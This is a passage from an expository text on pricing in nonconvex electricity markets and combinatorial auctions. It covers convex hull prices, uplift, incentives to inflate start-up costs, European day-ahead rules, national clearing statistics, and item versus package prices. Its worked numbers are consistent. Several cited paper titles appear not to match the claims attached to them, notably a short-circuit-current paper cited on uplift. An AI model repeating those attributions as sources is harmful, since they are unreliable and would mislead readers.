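For example, suppose demand is 130 MWh. Station 1 can produce up to 100 MWh at 20 per MWh, with no start-up cost. Station 2 can produce up to 100 MWh at 30 per MWh, plus a start-up cost of 1,000. The cheapest schedule runs station 1 at full output and has station 2 produce the remaining 30 MWh, which brings station 2's cost to 1,900. At every price in the table, this schedule maximizes station 1's profit.

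| Price | Station 2's best profit | Its profit at 30 MWh | Lost opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 0 | −700 | 700 |
| 50 | 1,000 | −400 | 1,400 |

Station 2 always prefers to produce either nothing or 100 MWh, so no price makes it choose 30. The convex hull price is 40, its average cost at full output. At that price the operator still has to pay it 700 to follow the schedule. This side payment, called uplift, equals the schedule's true cost of 3,900 minus the 3,200 it would cost if station 2 could start up by 30% for 30% of the start-up cost.

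Some operators pay a station only enough to cover its losses. *Pricing Short-Circuit Current via a Primal-Dual Formulation for Preserving Integrality Constraints* (2025) distinguishes this from compensation for lost opportunities. At a price of 50, station 2's loss is 400, but its lost opportunity cost is 1,400. The paper adds that side payments can make the market less transparent, making it harder for potential entrants to judge whether a new power station would be profitable.

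Side payments also reward exaggerating costs, as Milgrom and Watt point out. If station 2 reports a start-up cost of 1,500, the convex hull price rises to 45 and the side payment to 1,050. The station receives 2,400 in total for output that costs it 1,900, so the full 500 it added to its costs becomes profit.

US markets use convex hull pricing widely, according to *A Framework for Eliminating Paradoxical Orders in European Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* (2026), but exact prices are hard to compute for large systems over many hours. *Dual first-order methods for efficient computation of convex hull prices* (2025) notes that if the only complications are constant start-up costs and minimum times for staying on or off, the operator can find exact prices more easily by letting the on/off decisions take fractional values and taking the prices from the resulting program.

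European day-ahead auctions avoid side payments. According to Duguet and colleagues, these auctions choose prices and accepted orders together, so that no accepted order makes a loss. They may then reject orders that would be profitable at the final prices, and may lose some welfare.

In some countries, prices rarely fail to clear the market. In *Approximate Equilibria in Nonconvex Markets*, Hübner (2025) examined nine national auctions on 281 days in 2023. Prices cleared the market on 279 days in Poland, 239 in Austria and 231 in Switzerland, but on only 37 in Germany and 15 in the United Kingdom. These counts are based on treating the bids as truthful, although some companies may have market power.

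The difference follows the share of all-or-nothing bids. The volume of divisible bids was typically about 30 times that of package bids in Switzerland, but only about five times in France and Germany. Clearing can fail only if some participant is indifferent between packages at the minimising price and cannot accept anything in between. That participant is usually the marginal supplier, and the marginal bid is less often indivisible when there are fewer indivisible bids. Hübner calculates that a clearing price exists 60% of the time in a simple random market with five suppliers, three of whom make divisible bids. An auction of single spectrum licences has no divisible bids to balance supply and demand.

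### Approximate item prices or exact package prices

When no item prices clear the market, someone must forgo a gain or pay compensation for it. In F1, the auctioneer could refuse to sell bidder 2 an item at the posted price. This requires no payment, but bidder 2 can see that it would have gained from the purchase. Paying bidder 2 the missing 0.5 would compensate it, but would also give it a reason to overstate its value. If its true value for an item were 1, prices of (1.5, 1.5) would clear the market and it would get nothing. By claiming a value of 2, it could collect 0.5 without buying anything. Personalised package prices remove the need for compensation, though the two bidders then face different prices for the same item.

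The choice matters less when prices only guide the bidding. *iMLCA* (Lubin, Seuken and colleagues, 2020) lets bidders report upper and lower limits on their values instead of exact figures. Approximate linear clearing prices help determine which of these ranges a bidder must narrow. In a further phase, bidders narrow the ranges until the auctioneer can choose an allocation, even if no linear prices clear the market at the reported values. The auction calculates winners' payments from the reported values, not from the approximate prices. In simulations, it was as efficient as an earlier auction that required exact values.

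When winners pay the posted prices, whether item prices or package prices are better depends on the market. If bidders value many packages and the integrality gap is small, item prices lose little, while an auction such as iBundle may need thousands of package prices. Package prices are better in the market with ten bidders and 45 items, where item prices leave a regret of at least 4 even though the market is worth only 1. That market clears exactly with a single price of 1 for any package that contains everything some bidder wants, if all other packages are free.
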